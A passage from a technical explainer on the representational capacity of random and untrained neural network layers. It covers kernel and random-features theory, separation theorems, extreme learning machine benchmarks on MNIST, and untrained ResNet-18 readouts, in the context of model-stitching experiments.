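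Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured these quantities in networks trained on ImageNet. They gave lower and upper bounds on the capacity for clouds of *M* points each. The capacity is 2/*M* clouds per unit if the points are grouped arbitrarily, because every point then counts separately, and 2 if each cloud collapses to a single point. For 512 units and 5,000 images per category, the bounds are about 0.2 and 1,024 categories. Ten categories fall between these bounds, so whether they can be separated depends on the geometry of the clouds.

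In AlexNet, using the tenth of the images in each category with the highest scores, the average effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The capacity rose, most of all in the last layers. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the clouds with balls of the same radius and dimension, the capacity stayed nearly the same, so these two numbers largely determine it. By these figures, *R*·√*D* fell from about 12 to about 3.6. This is a large improvement, but AlexNet was still not close to the limit of one point per category that trained networks approach.

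They also ran two controls. Shuffling images between categories removed the gain, as expected if the gain comes from bunching. An untrained network with the same architecture showed very little improvement over the raw pixels, in which the clouds were almost indistinguishable from random points. This shows that training produces most of the bunching, but it does not settle whether random layers make categories decodable, because capacity is a strict standard. It requires every image in a sample to be on the correct side, for random groupings of categories, and it is measured per unit. A readout of an untrained layer might still classify most images correctly, and a random layer much wider than AlexNet's might do better still.

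Capacity also averages over labellings that may be of no interest. Cohen and colleagues found that clustering among the cloud centres lowers capacity, because random labels often split neighbouring categories, but noted that it may help with particular tasks. If all the animal clouds lie together, it is easier to separate animals from objects but harder to separate a random half of the categories from the rest. A stitching experiment uses one specific task, so capacity is only a rough guide to the stitching penalty.

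More recent work replaces some of the idealised assumptions with direct measurement. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) projects the activations onto random subspaces to find the critical dimension, which is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable at least half the time. Capacity is the number of clouds divided by the critical dimension. For example, if ten clouds need 40 dimensions, the capacity is 0.25, and a layer of 512 units has far more dimensions than the task needs. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory to readouts of continuous quantities, for which capacity also falls as the clouds gain dimensions.

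A stitching connector attached to a late layer of a good classifier therefore receives a few fairly compact clouds of points rather than 50,000 unrelated points. A later experiment with clusters of random noise shows that training is not the only way to produce compact clouds.

### Mixed selectivity and the cost of separating everything

Neuroscientists used the same counting argument to explain the confusing responses of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible behaviour. Many of these neurons respond to combinations of variables, such as a particular picture appearing second in a sequence, rather than to the picture or its position alone. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues named this property "mixed selectivity" in 2013. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, their analysis found that a population has higher dimensionality when single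 neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when they respond to one condition or to a weighted sum of several. The number of classifications a linear readout can perform grows exponentially with that dimensionality.

The XOR count shows why the mixture has to be nonlinear. If every neuron responds to one of the two variables or to a weighted sum of them, the readout has *d* = 3, no matter how many neurons there are. Adding one neuron that responds to the product raises *d* to 4.

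Random wiring easily produces neurons with mixed selectivity. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a reservoir network (a recurrent network in which only the readout learns) showed mixed selectivity. The brain seems to be less random. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that models with fixed random inputs only partly explained the mixed selectivity in recordings from monkeys. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both regions. So high dimensionality may be a useful property of prefrontal activity without being its main organising principle.

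High dimensionality can also make it harder to generalise. Suppose an animal sees two numbers in turn and must report whether they are the same, a larger version of XOR. If its neural code gives every pair of numbers its own dimension, a readout can learn any rule about the pairs, but learning the answer for (2, 2) and (3, 3) does nothing for (4, 4), whose dimension the readout has never used. The new pair is ambiguous in Cover's sense, because hyperplanes that fit the training pairs can give it either label. A code with a single "same or different" dimension allows far fewer rules, but the same-or-different rule carries over to new pairs immediately.

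*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports both kinds of code, one after the other, in recordings from monkeys doing a task of this kind. Prefrontal activity first encoded the numbers and their order in detail, then shifted to a low-dimensional code for the decision that did not depend on the particular numbers. A readout of the decision generalised to pairs of numbers not used to train it.

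A random nonlinear layer falls between these two codes. It can be wide enough to make almost any labelling linearly separable, but similar inputs usually produce similar activations, so what a readout learns about one input partly carries over to its neighbours. How much carries over depends on which inputs the layer maps to similar activations, and Cover's count does not measure this.

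## What random-features kernels guarantee and what they cannot learn

Kernel theory describes which inputs a layer represents as similar, which Cover's count does not address. For random layers, the theory gives guarantees about new inputs as well as training inputs. It can also be used to prove that some simple-looking tasks cannot be solved with any random layer of realistic width.

### A kernel measures similarity

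A kernel is a function *k(x, y)* that scores how similar two inputs are and that equals an inner product of features:

*k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y)*

for some map φ from inputs to vectors. The Gaussian kernel, *exp(−‖x − y‖²/2)*, equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its feature vectors have infinitely many entries, but nobody has to compute them, because learning methods need only the inner products.

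Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, shows why the inner products are enough. Suppose part of the readout's weight vector is perpendicular to the feature vectors of all the training examples. That part changes no training score and only adds to the penalty, so the best readout doesn't have it. The best weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, and the score of a new input *x* is

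*f(x) = Σ cᵢ·k(xᵢ, x)*

where the sum runs over the training examples *xᵢ*. Each example influences the score in proportion to its similarity to *x*. The method predicts well only if inputs that the kernel scores as similar tend to have similar labels.

The same argument applies to a ridge readout on the activations *h(x)* of a network layer, with *h(x)·h(y)* as the kernel. The readout's predictions depend on the layer only through these inner products, so two layers with the same inner products give identical predictions, even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.

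### How a random layer approximates a kernel

A kernel predictor has to compare each new input with the training examples, which is slow when there are many. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), avoided this cost with a small random layer whose inner products are close to those of the kernel. Write *d* for the number of entries in the input (Cover's count used it for the number of activations) and *D* for the number of random features. For a kernel that depends only on the difference *x − y*, the method is:

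1. Draw *D*/2 random weight vectors *w* from a probability distribution that belongs to the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, every entry of *w* comes from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each input *x* and each *w*, compute cos(*w·x*) and sin(*w·x*), which is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn. Divide all *D* numbers by √(*D*/2) and call the result *z(x)*.
3. Use *z(x)·z(y)* in place of *k(x, y)*.
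4. Fit a ridge readout on *z(x)*. The random weights never change.

Step 3 works because of the identity

cos(*w·x*)cos(*w·y*) + sin(*w·x*)sin(*w·y*) = cos(*w·(x − y)*)

The inner product *z(x)·z(y)* is thus the average of cos(*w·(x − y)*) over the random draws. Its expected value is the Fourier transform of the distribution of *w*. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous kernel of this kind, scaled so that *k(x, x)* = 1, is the Fourier transform of some probability distribution. For standard normal weights, the expected value is *exp(−‖x − y‖²/2)*.

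The error shrinks like that of any average of independent samples. For the Gaussian kernel, a single cos(*w·(x − y)*) has variance (1 − *k²*)²/2, where *k* is the exact kernel value, so the variance is at most 1/2. The average of *D*/2 such terms has a standard deviation of at most √(1/2)/√(*D*/2) = 1/√*D*. This bound is about 0.03 for 1,000 features and 0.01 for 10,000, and halving it takes four times as many features. For example, two inputs at distance 1 have a kernel value of 0.61, and 1,000 random features typically estimate it to within about 0.02.

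The dimension *d* does not appear in this calculation, so for a given pair of inputs the method is as accurate for images as for single numbers. Rahimi and Recht use a bound that implies that, with 10,000 features, the chance of an error above 0.1 for a given pair is less than one in ten billion. They also prove that the error is below ε for all pairs in a bounded region if the number of features is of order *d*/ε², times a logarithmic factor.

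Random ReLU layers approximate a kernel in the same way. If the weights are normally distributed and there are no offsets, the average product of two inputs' activations tends to

*‖x‖·‖y‖·(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ) / 2π*

where θ is the angle between *x* and *y*. Two such layers with independent weights approximate the same kernel. Measures based on inner products, such as CKA, will therefore score them as similar, although neither has learned anything. Their similarity comes from the design of the layer and from the inputs, which is worth remembering whenever two networks of the same design look alike.

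### How many features it takes to match the kernel

Approximating the inner products is a means to good predictions. Rahimi and Recht's sequel, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), bounds the prediction error directly. It allows any bounded nonlinear feature φ(*x*; *w*) with random parameters *w*, such as a threshold applied to one randomly chosen input. With *n* training examples and *D* features, the expected loss of the fitted readout exceeds that of the best function in a comparison class by at most about

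*C·(1/√n + 1/√D)*

up to factors for the choice of loss and the desired confidence. The comparison class contains the functions *f(x)* = ∫ α(*w*)·φ(*x*; *w*) d*w* for which |α(*w*)| ≤ *C·p(w)*, where *p* is the density from which the experimenter draws *w*. In other words, *f* is a weighted mixture of all possible features, and it may not rely heavily on features that the random draw rarely produces.

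The proof weights each drawn feature by α(*w*)/(*D·p(w)*) to compensate for how often that feature is drawn. The weighted sum is again an average of *D* independent terms, none larger than *C*, so it differs from *f* by about *C*/√*D*.

The constant *C* can make the bound useless. If a target puts total weight 1 on features from a small region of *w*-space, then *C* is at least 1 divided by the probability that a random draw lands in that region. In high dimensions this probability can be exponentially small, and then *C*/√*D* is large at any feasible width.

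*Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2016) shows that ridge regression on *n* training examples needs only about √*n*·log *n* random features to reach an excess error of order 1/√*n*. Earlier results had suggested about *n* features for this rate. With 50,000 training examples, √*n*·log *n* is about 2,400 (times an unspecified constant), which is close to the 2,048 channels in the last layers of ResNet-50. Excess error is measured against the best predictor in the kernel's function space, which the guarantee assumes exists, and even that predictor may be poor. Some problems allow faster learning rates, but reaching them may require more features unless the features are drawn from a distribution suited to the problem.

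*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) also compares *M* random combinations of a kernel's features with the best *M* features, which are the directions in which the kernel's infinite feature vector varies most. For hard targets, both give the same laws for how the error falls during training, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in *M*. The two may differ for easier targets, a case the paper leaves open.

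In practice, the number of features needed also varies with the task. On a census task, Rahimi and Recht's method matched an exact kernel classifier with 500 random weight vectors (14.9% error against 15.1%). On a forest-cover task, their method had an 11.6% error even with 5,000 vectors, against 2.2% for the exact classifier. They thought the forest-cover task required something closer to memorisation. Random features that approximate a different kernel, one that better preserves which inputs are close together, reached 2.2%.

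### Theorems that random layers separate two classes

Other theorems give conditions under which a random network makes two classes linearly separable, without using the kernel. Unlike Cover's theorem, which applies to a finite set of points, they also apply to classes with infinitely many members, such as all possible pictures of cats. They assume that the inputs lie in a ball and that every member of one class is at least δ away from every member of the other.

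Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, proved that two random ReLU layers can make two classes linearly separable if the layers are wide enough. Each unit computes ReLU(*w·x + b*), with normally distributed weights and an offset *b* drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. The offsets are necessary because without them, a ReLU layer maps 2*x* to the midpoint between its outputs for *x* and 3*x*. If *x* and 3*x* belong to one class and 2*x* to the other, no hyperplane can separate the classes, however wide the layer.

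For finite classes the proof goes as follows:

1. Each first-layer unit corresponds to a random hyperplane in the input space. The chance that it separates a given pair of points from opposite classes is of order δ/λ. A layer whose width grows only with the logarithm of the number of points separates every such pair many times.
2. Take one point of the minus class and add up the first-layer units that output zero for it. The sum is zero at that point and positive for every point of the plus class. A hyperplane can therefore cut off each minus point from the whole plus class, though usually a different hyperplane for each point.
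3. If the second layer is wide enough, it will contain, for each minus point, a unit that is positive at that point and zero on the whole plus class. Adding up these units gives a score that is positive on the minus class and zero on the plus class, so a threshold just above zero separates them.

Step 3 requires a wide layer because a random hyperplane rarely separates one point from an entire class. The required width grows exponentially with the square of the classes' Gaussian mean width, the average distance a set extends in a random direction. This mean width is about √*d* for a set that fills the unit ball, at most about √*r* for a set in an *r*-dimensional subspace, and about √(log *N*) for *N* points. The exponent is therefore of order *d* in the worst case and much smaller for structured data. It also contains a factor of δ⁻⁸, so halving the distance between the classes multiplies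 the exponent by at least 256. For finite sets, Dirksen and colleagues expect that better proofs could lower these numbers.

*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) shows that one random ReLU layer can also make two classes linearly separable. The proof lists the points from farthest to nearest the origin. For each point, there is a hyperplane that separates it from all the opposite-class points later in the list, and a wide enough random layer contains a suitable unit for every point. The proof then sets the readout's weights from the end of the list to the beginning. Each new weight corrects the score of its own point without causing any point already handled to be misclassified.

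The guarantees are numerically very weak. The first bound on the number of units is log(*N*/η)/*p*, where *N* is the number of points (or of small balls needed to cover the classes), η is the permitted chance of failure, and *p* contains the factor (δ²/8)^*d* for inputs in the unit ball. With only ten input dimensions and δ = 0.5, *p* is about 10^−17, so the theorem requires more than 10^17 units. A second bound replaces *d* in the exponent with a quantity *k* that grows with the squared Gaussian width of the data and with 1/δ⁴. For data that fill the ball, the squared Gaussian width is of order *d*, so this bound is still exponential in *d*, although Ghosal and colleagues say that it overcomes the curse of dimensionality.

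The guaranteed margin, the gap between the separating hyperplane and the nearest point, is even less useful. Each weight in the construction must outweigh the ones set before it, so the margin can shrink exponentially with the number of points. For 100 points in the ten-dimensional example, the guarantee is below 10^−280. The true margin may be much larger, but Dirksen and colleagues point out that a readout learned from examples needs a reasonable margin to do well on new inputs. These theorems show that separating hyperplanes exist, but they give little indication of whether training on a few thousand labelled examples would find one that generalises.

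### Classes that lie in different subspaces

The numbers improve a great deal under a stronger assumption. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, suppose that each of two classes lies in its own *r*-dimensional subspace and that the subspaces meet only at the origin. They use a single random layer with squared outputs, (*w·x*)². With probability at least 1 − η, the classes become linearly separable if the width is of order

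*r³·log(r/η) / sin²θ*

where θ is the smallest angle between the two subspaces. The dimension *d* of the input does not matter.

A wide enough layer of random quadratic units (*wᵢ·x*)² makes two *r*-dimensional subspaces that meet only at zero linearly separable. A weighted sum of the units, Σ *vᵢ*(*wᵢ·x*)², equals *xᵀAx*, where *A* = Σ *vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ* is a symmetric matrix. Let *P₁* and *P₂* project onto the two subspaces, and choose *A* = *P₁* − *P₂*. For a nonzero *x* in the first subspace, the score is ‖*x*‖² − ‖*P₂x*‖², which is positive because *x* is not in the second subspace. The score is likewise negative for a nonzero *x* in the second. Only the effect of *A* on the 2*r* dimensions that the subspaces span together matters, and a symmetric matrix on that space has *r*(2*r* + 1) free entries. With that many random units, some choice of *vᵢ* produces the required matrix, which takes 210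 units for *r* = 10 and 7,260 for *r* = 60. Near this minimum width, the weights can be very large, and then small departures from the subspaces would spoil the separation.

Xu and colleagues argue that their theorem gives widths close to those of real networks, about 1,000 (10³) for CIFAR-10, if the images in each category span roughly ten dimensions. But they also found that most CIFAR-10 categories need 60 to 120 of the 3,072 directions to capture 99% of the overall size of the images, which would raise the width to at least 60³, or 216,000. Categories of real photographs also share directions such as overall brightness, so the smallest angle between them is probably close to zero, where the bound becomes infinite. The paper's experiments suggest that ReLU layers need widths similar to those of squared-output layers, so the theorem's use of squared outputs may not matter much.

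### Targets that random features cannot learn

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) shows what random features can and cannot learn when the input has no structure, with *x* uniformly distributed on a sphere in *d* dimensions. Any target function on the sphere is a sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. If the number of features *D* lies well between *d^ℓ* and *d^(ℓ+1)*, the best readout fits the parts up to degree ℓ almost perfectly and the higher parts not at all, even with unlimited training data. As *D* grows, the error falls in steps, near *d*, *d²*, *d³* and so on.

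The steps arise because random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The layer therefore has no bias towards the particular polynomial that the task requires. To represent a polynomial of degree ℓ in *d* variables, it has to cover almost the whole space of such polynomials, which has roughly *d^ℓ*/ℓ! dimensions. For an image of 3,072 unstructured pixel values, *d²* is about 9.4 million. The theorem gives only the power of *d*, not the constant, but the order of magnitude is right, since the space of pure quadratics has 4.7 million dimensions.

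XOR can also be posed as the product of two particular pixels out of 3,072. A single hidden unit that computed this product would solve the task, as would four ReLU units when the pixels are 1 or −1. A random layer with 100,000 units would do no better than guessing the average, despite the simplicity of the target, because its weights are chosen without regard to which two pixels matter. Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with 20 to 100 inputs and a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Random ReLU features again did no better than a constant prediction.

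The amount of training data sets a similar limit. If *n*, the number of examples, is well below *d^(ℓ+1)*, a kernel method whose kernel doesn't change when the inputs are rotated can learn at most the parts of the target of degree ℓ or lower. This includes infinitely wide random layers. On 50,000 images with 3,072 unstructured pixels, such a method would learn only the linear part of the target, regardless of width. The layer could fit all the training labels, as Cover's theorem suggests, and still predict new labels no better than a linear classifier on the pixels.

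ReLU units without offsets are further restricted. Since ReLU(*u*) = (*u* + |*u*|)/2, each unit computes a linear function plus a function that stays the same when *x* changes sign. No weighted sum of such units, however many, can produce the product of three pixels, which changes sign with *x* and is not linear. Adding random offsets removes this restriction.

### The single-neuron result

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) contains the best-known negative result. It concerns approximating a single ReLU neuron, ReLU(*w\*·x + b\**), with normally distributed inputs. If a readout of *D* random features approximates the neuron with a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then *D* times the readout's largest weight must be exponentially large in the input dimension *d*. The theorem covers random networks of any depth whose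 first layer applies a random linear map. A second version covers features drawn from any fixed distribution, including kernels, but only shows that some neuron is hard to approximate. Gradient descent can learn single neurons efficiently, so random features cannot account for everything that trained networks do.

The proof adds only 6*d²* + 1 ReLU neurons and a constant to form a rapidly oscillating wave along the direction *w\**. In high dimensions, a wave in a random direction has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance, so random features with moderate readout weights cannot approximate it. If they could approximate each neuron well, they could also approximate the wave, so they must fail to approximate at least one neuron well.

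The theorem shows only that random features cannot approximate a neuron to extreme precision. Its target neuron has a weight vector of length *d³*, so the neuron's output is enormous, and a squared error of 1/50 is tiny by comparison. Scaling the neuron down by *d³* gives weights of length 1 and a required squared error of 1/(50*d⁶*), which is 2 × 10^−14 for *d* = 100.

The results of Ghorbani and colleagues give a better idea of ordinary accuracy. For a ReLU neuron with weights of length 1 and no offset, their formula implies that random features account for about 73% of the variance of the neuron's output when *D* is between *d* and *d²*, and about 97% when it is between *d²* and *d³*. The remaining error does not shrink until *D* reaches the next power of *d*, but a 97% approximation may be enough for a classifier, which only needs to give the correct class the highest score.

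Yehudai and Shamir also prove that sufficiently wide networks trained near their random starting weights learn low-degree polynomials. The width their proof requires grows like (12*d*)^(12*k²*) for polynomials of degree *k* in *d* variables, which is more than 10^99 for a quadratic in ten variables. The step thresholds of Ghorbani and colleagues are a far better guide to the width needed.

### How the structure of images changes the limits

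Both negative results assume that inputs spread evenly in all *d* directions, but images don't. If the inputs lie in a subspace of *d₁* dimensions, then *w·x* depends only on the part of *w* inside the subspace. That part is still random with no preferred direction, so the layer behaves as if the input had *d₁* entries. Ghorbani and colleagues expected a similar reduction in dimension for data close to such a subspace. They did not expect it when only the target is low-dimensional, as in the two-pixel example, unless one chooses the random weights to point along the relevant directions.

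Xu and colleagues cite estimates, based on distances between neighbouring images, that common image collections have an intrinsic dimension of 40 or less. A curved 40-dimensional surface can span many more than 40 linear dimensions, so 100 may be more realistic given their subspace measurements. The table gives rough thresholds for the three cases.

| Effective dimension | Features for degree 2 | Features for degree 3 | Highest degree learnable from 50,000 images |
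|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 9.4 million | 29 billion | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 2 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 2, close to 3 |

These estimates are only orders of magnitude, because the theorems hold in the limit of infinite dimension, but they still suggest that the effective dimension of the data matters more than the number of pixels. Random layers with thousands of units could learn most quadratic structure in natural images, but not in random noise with the same number of pixels.

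A fully connected random layer cannot use the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. Its weights are equally likely in any arrangement, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference on average. A random convolutional layer can use it, because each unit takes input from only a small patch and the same weights apply everywhere. The lower bounds for rotation-invariant kernels therefore do not apply to convolutional layers. Most stitching experiments on images use convolutional networks, and an untrained sender of that type may do better than these theorems suggest.

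### What "almost any rich representation" has to mean

According to the decodability explanation, a task's categories are linearly decodable from almost any rich high-dimensional representation. A rich layer must have at least three properties. It must be nonlinear, because a linear readout of a linear layer can compute only what a linear readout of the input could. Its width must be large relative to d^k, where d is the effective dimension of the data and k is the degree of the patterns the task involves. And it must keep different inputs distinguishable.

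Wide random layers usually have this last property, and Dirksen and colleagues prove that a wide random ReLU layer with offsets approximately preserves the distances between nearby points. This property can weaken with depth. By the formula for the ReLU kernel, two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one random layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. In a deep untrained network without residual connections, all inputs eventually point in nearly the same direction, so the readout must amplify tiny differences between them. This may partly explain why Bansal and colleagues found the highest penalties for an untrained sender at the later layers, although some of their networks had residual connections, which weaken the effect.

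The remaining condition is on the task, where inputs that the layer's kernel scores as similar must mostly have the same label, or the target must at least consist mainly of low-degree patterns in the data. A linear readout of the same random layer could tell photographs of ships from photographs of frogs and fail completely to predict the product of two pixels. Almost any representation can therefore work, but only for some tasks, and the theory does not guarantee that a given image task is simple enough.

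When the cut comes just before the receiver's final classifier, the stitched network is a linear readout of the sender. If the sender is wide and random, that readout is approximately a kernel classifier, and the stitching penalty measures how much worse this fixed kernel does on the task than the trained network. A small penalty means that the task is easy for the kernel, so a successful stitch between two trained networks is weak evidence that they share a code. If a trained sender succeeds where the untrained one fails, it must have learned features that make the categories decodable, though not necessarily the receiver's features.

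## Measured accuracy of extreme learning machines and untrained networks

Researchers cannot tell from theory whether the categories of a given image collection are simple enough for random features, so they have to train readouts on random layers and count the errors. The longest series of such measurements comes from extreme learning machines, which are networks with one hidden layer of random weights where only the linear readout is trained.

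### How an extreme learning machine works

Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, describe the method in three steps.

1. Choose a number of hidden units *M*. Draw each unit's weights *w* and offset *b* at random, and never change them.
2. Run all *N* training inputs through the layer and write the activations into a table *H*, with one row per input and one column per unit. The entry for input *x* and a given unit is *g(w·x + b)*, where *g* is a fixed nonlinear function.
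3. Write the desired outputs into a table *T*, with one row per input and one column per category. Compute all the readout weights at once as β = *H⁺T*.

*H⁺* is the pseudoinverse of *H*, the operation also used in the formula for the connector. When there are more inputs than units, *H⁺T* is the readout with the smallest squared error on the training inputs. If several readouts tie, it is the one with the smallest weights. When *M* equals *N* and *g* is infinitely differentiable, *H* is invertible with probability one, so the network fits any targets exactly. As with Cover's count, an exact fit does not show how accurate the network will be on new inputs.

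McDonnell, Tissera and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Simple and Accurate Handwritten Digit Classification*, add a penalty *c* on large weights, which changes the formula to

β = (*HᵀH* + *cI*)⁻¹*HᵀT*

This is ridge regression on random features, so the kernel theory applies to it directly.

Their main test was MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, of which 60,000 are for training. With 10,000 hidden units, *H* has 600 million entries and takes up about 4.5 GB. The least-squares problem has 600,000 equations, one for every pairing of an image with a category, and 100,000 unknown weights. The computer doesn't need to hold all of *H* at once, because *HᵀH* is a sum with one term per image and can be added up in batches. *HᵀH* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns however many images there are, and all ten categories share it. The other 7.84 million weights,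 between the pixels and the hidden units, keep their random initial values. On a laptop of the time, McDonnell and colleagues trained a network with 1,600 hidden units in 12 seconds and one with 15,000 in about 15 minutes.

An extreme learning machine is an untrained one-layer sender followed by a linear readout, so its accuracy also estimates the accuracy that sender can reach when stitched to a trained network's final classifier.

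### Who had the idea first

The name "extreme learning machine" has been controversial. Wang and Wan (2008) argued in *Comments on “The Extreme Learning Machine”* that the method was old and needed no new name. They cited Broomhead and Lowe, who in 1988 fixed the hidden units of a radial basis function network (whose units respond to the distance between the input and a centre) and solved for the output weights with the pseudoinverse. They also cited Pao and colleagues' random vector functional-link network of the early 1990s, which had random hidden units and trained output weights. According to Wang and Wan, it differed from the extreme learning machine only in having extra direct connections from the input to the output.

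Huang replied in the same issue that Lowe's networks chose only the centres at random, while a single width, shared by all units, had to suit the problem. In *What are Extreme Learning Machines?* (Huang, 2015) he also took up a 1992 paper by Schmidt, Kraaijveld and Duin on networks with random weights. He wrote the three designs side by side:

- Schmidt and colleagues: *f(x)* = Σ βᵢ*g(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)* + *b*
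- Pao and colleagues: *f(x)* = Σ βᵢ*g(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)* + *a·x*
- Huang: *f(x)* = Σ βᵢ*G(wᵢ, bᵢ, x)*, where *G* can be almost any nonlinear unit, or even a small network

Huang argues mostly from theory. Schmidt and colleagues reported experiments on three artificial data sets but gave no proofs. Huang reads Igelnik and Pao's proof for the functional-link network as covering only units whose offsets depend on the training data. His own theorems allow every hidden parameter to be random and independent of the data.

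The theorems may well be new, but *Stochastic Configuration Networks* (2017) dates the two-step training procedure, random hidden weights followed by least squares, to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Huang and colleagues themselves credited Tamura and Tateishi with an earlier proof that *N* random sigmoid units can fit *N* examples.

For stitching, the small differences between the formulas matter more than who gets credit. The 1992 network has an output offset, so it is exactly the linear readout *Vh + a* of a random layer. With Pao's extra term, the readout receives the raw input as well as the random features. Residual networks do something similar, because each block adds its input to its output. This may be one reason untrained residual networks give good readouts.

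### The benchmarks of 2006

Huang and colleagues compared their method with networks of the same shape whose weights were all trained, and with support vector machines (SVMs), which are kernel classifiers. Most of the tasks had fewer than 60 input numbers per example. On a diabetes diagnosis task, 20 random units classified 77.6% of test cases correctly, compared with 74.7% for a trained network and 77.3% for an SVM. About 65% of the women in the data did not have diabetes, so always predicting no diabetes would have scored about 65%. On satellite images with 36 measurements per example, 500 random units scored 89.0% and a trained network with 100 units scored 82.3%. On a forest-cover task, 200 random units scored 90.2% and an SVM scored 89.9%.

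These comparisons favor the random networks because the baselines were weak. The trained network on the satellite task scored 95.3% on its training data, so it had overfitted badly, and later training methods would have done better. The SVM on the forest-cover task had an error of 10.1%. A year later, Rahimi and Recht's exact kernel classifier had an error of 2.2% on forest-cover data, although not necessarily with the same training examples. The 2006 results still show that a few hundred random units suffice for many small tasks, as expected from the theory when inputs have so few dimensions.

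### Digits: error against width

MNIST has more inputs, and its results are much better documented. The table gives test errors reported by McDonnell and colleagues, who ran some of the networks themselves and took the other results from earlier publications. Random guessing gives an error of about 90%, and a linear classifier on the raw pixels gives about 8%.

| Network | Hidden units | Test error |
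|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1,000 | 6.05% |
| Random weights | 7,840 | 2.75% |
| Random weights, each unit limited to a random patch | 15,000 | 1.48% |
| Weights built from training images, random patches | 15,000 | 0.99% |
| All weights trained (1990s) | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| Least-squares readout, hidden weights also trained | 2,048 | 1.45% |
| LeNet-5, a trained convolutional network (1990s) | – | 0.95% |
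| Best trained network as of 2015, no added training images | – | 0.39% |

With 1,000 units, the random layer is only slightly better than the pixels themselves. Going from 1,000 to 7,840 units more than halves the error, or cuts it by roughly a quarter for each doubling of width. At that rate, a plain random layer would need about 40,000 units to match the trained layer of 2,048, but the rate probably wouldn't hold. McDonnell and colleagues found that the error fell more slowly as networks approached 10,000 units and hardly at all beyond 15,000, while the error on the training images kept falling.

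They attribute the plateau to overfitting, and the counting argument suggests why it begins at around 15,000 units. A readout of that width has four training images per weight, which is roughly the capacity for labellings that mark one point in ten as positive, as each digit's classifier must do. The readout is nearly able to fit arbitrary labels at this width, so its almost perfect fit to the training images is no longer evidence that it will classify new images well.

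Restricting each unit to a random rectangle of the image improved accuracy with less computation than adding units. The procedure, which still doesn't use the labels, draws a rectangle of at least ten pixels for every unit and sets all the weights outside it to zero. (McDonnell and colleagues also kept the rectangles away from the blank border of the images.) Each unit then responds to a local detail such as a stroke, as units in a convolutional layer do, instead of a mixture of pixels from all over the image.

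The results below 1% need more caution because McDonnell and colleagues built the hidden weights from labelled training images. One recipe multiplies the images of one digit by random signs and adds them up. Another takes the difference between two images of different digits, which makes the unit sensitive to what distinguishes them. Neither recipe involves gradual training, but both put information about the categories into the hidden layer. An untrained sender has no such information, so 1.48% is the fair figure for comparison. The same caution applies to their result on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories, where 10,000 units built this way classified up to 94.8% of the images correctly, within 3 points of the best methods at the time.

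Even with this correction, a random layer classifies more than 98% of digits correctly. It makes about 1.5 times as many errors as LeNet-5 and nearly four times as many as the best network of 2015.

### Untrained deep networks

Stitching experiments usually involve deep networks, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues measured linear readouts at successive depths of an untrained one, ResNet-18. This residual network has 17 convolutional layers before its classifier. The input images were either greyscale MNIST digits or plain patches in one of ten colours, with the colour as the category. They trained each readout on the activations for 20 passes through the data and repeated the experiment five times.

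| Readout taken before | Colour patches | Greyscale digits |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 100% | 97.9% |
| Block 2 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Block 3 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 93.8% |
| Final linear layer | 100% | 82.9% |

Chance is 10% in both columns, and a ResNet-18 trained on the digits gets 99.0% right. The untrained network is 1.1 points behind the trained one before the first block, 0.7 points behind before the second and third, and 16 points behind before the final layer. Its features before the final layer are less useful than the raw pixels, from which a linear classifier gets about 92% right.

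The perfect scores for colour reflect an easy task. Every patch of a given colour is almost the same image, so the inputs already form ten tight clusters, and the network only has to keep them distinct. In a smaller untrained network, similar in design to LeNet, mean accuracy for colour ranged from 88% to 99% depending on the layer, and the standard deviation across the five runs was 9 points after the last pooling layer. For the digits, accuracy fell steadily from 95.1% after the first convolution to 86.2% after the second pooling layer.

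The results on colour are probably uneven because LeNet designs have few channels. A plain patch produces nearly the same activations at every grid position, so the readout receives little more than one number per channel. If the random weights happen to leave several channels at zero for all ten colours, some colours may become impossible to tell apart. ResNet-18 starts with 64 channels, which makes this very unlikely.

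These accuracies are probably somewhat too low, because Smith and colleagues did no tuning, and they note that longer training or better settings might reveal more linear separability. At the last cut, a stitch is equivalent to a readout, so stitching an untrained ResNet-18 to one trained on digits there should lower accuracy by about 16 points, or somewhat less with a better-trained readout.

### Why random depth hurts and random width helps

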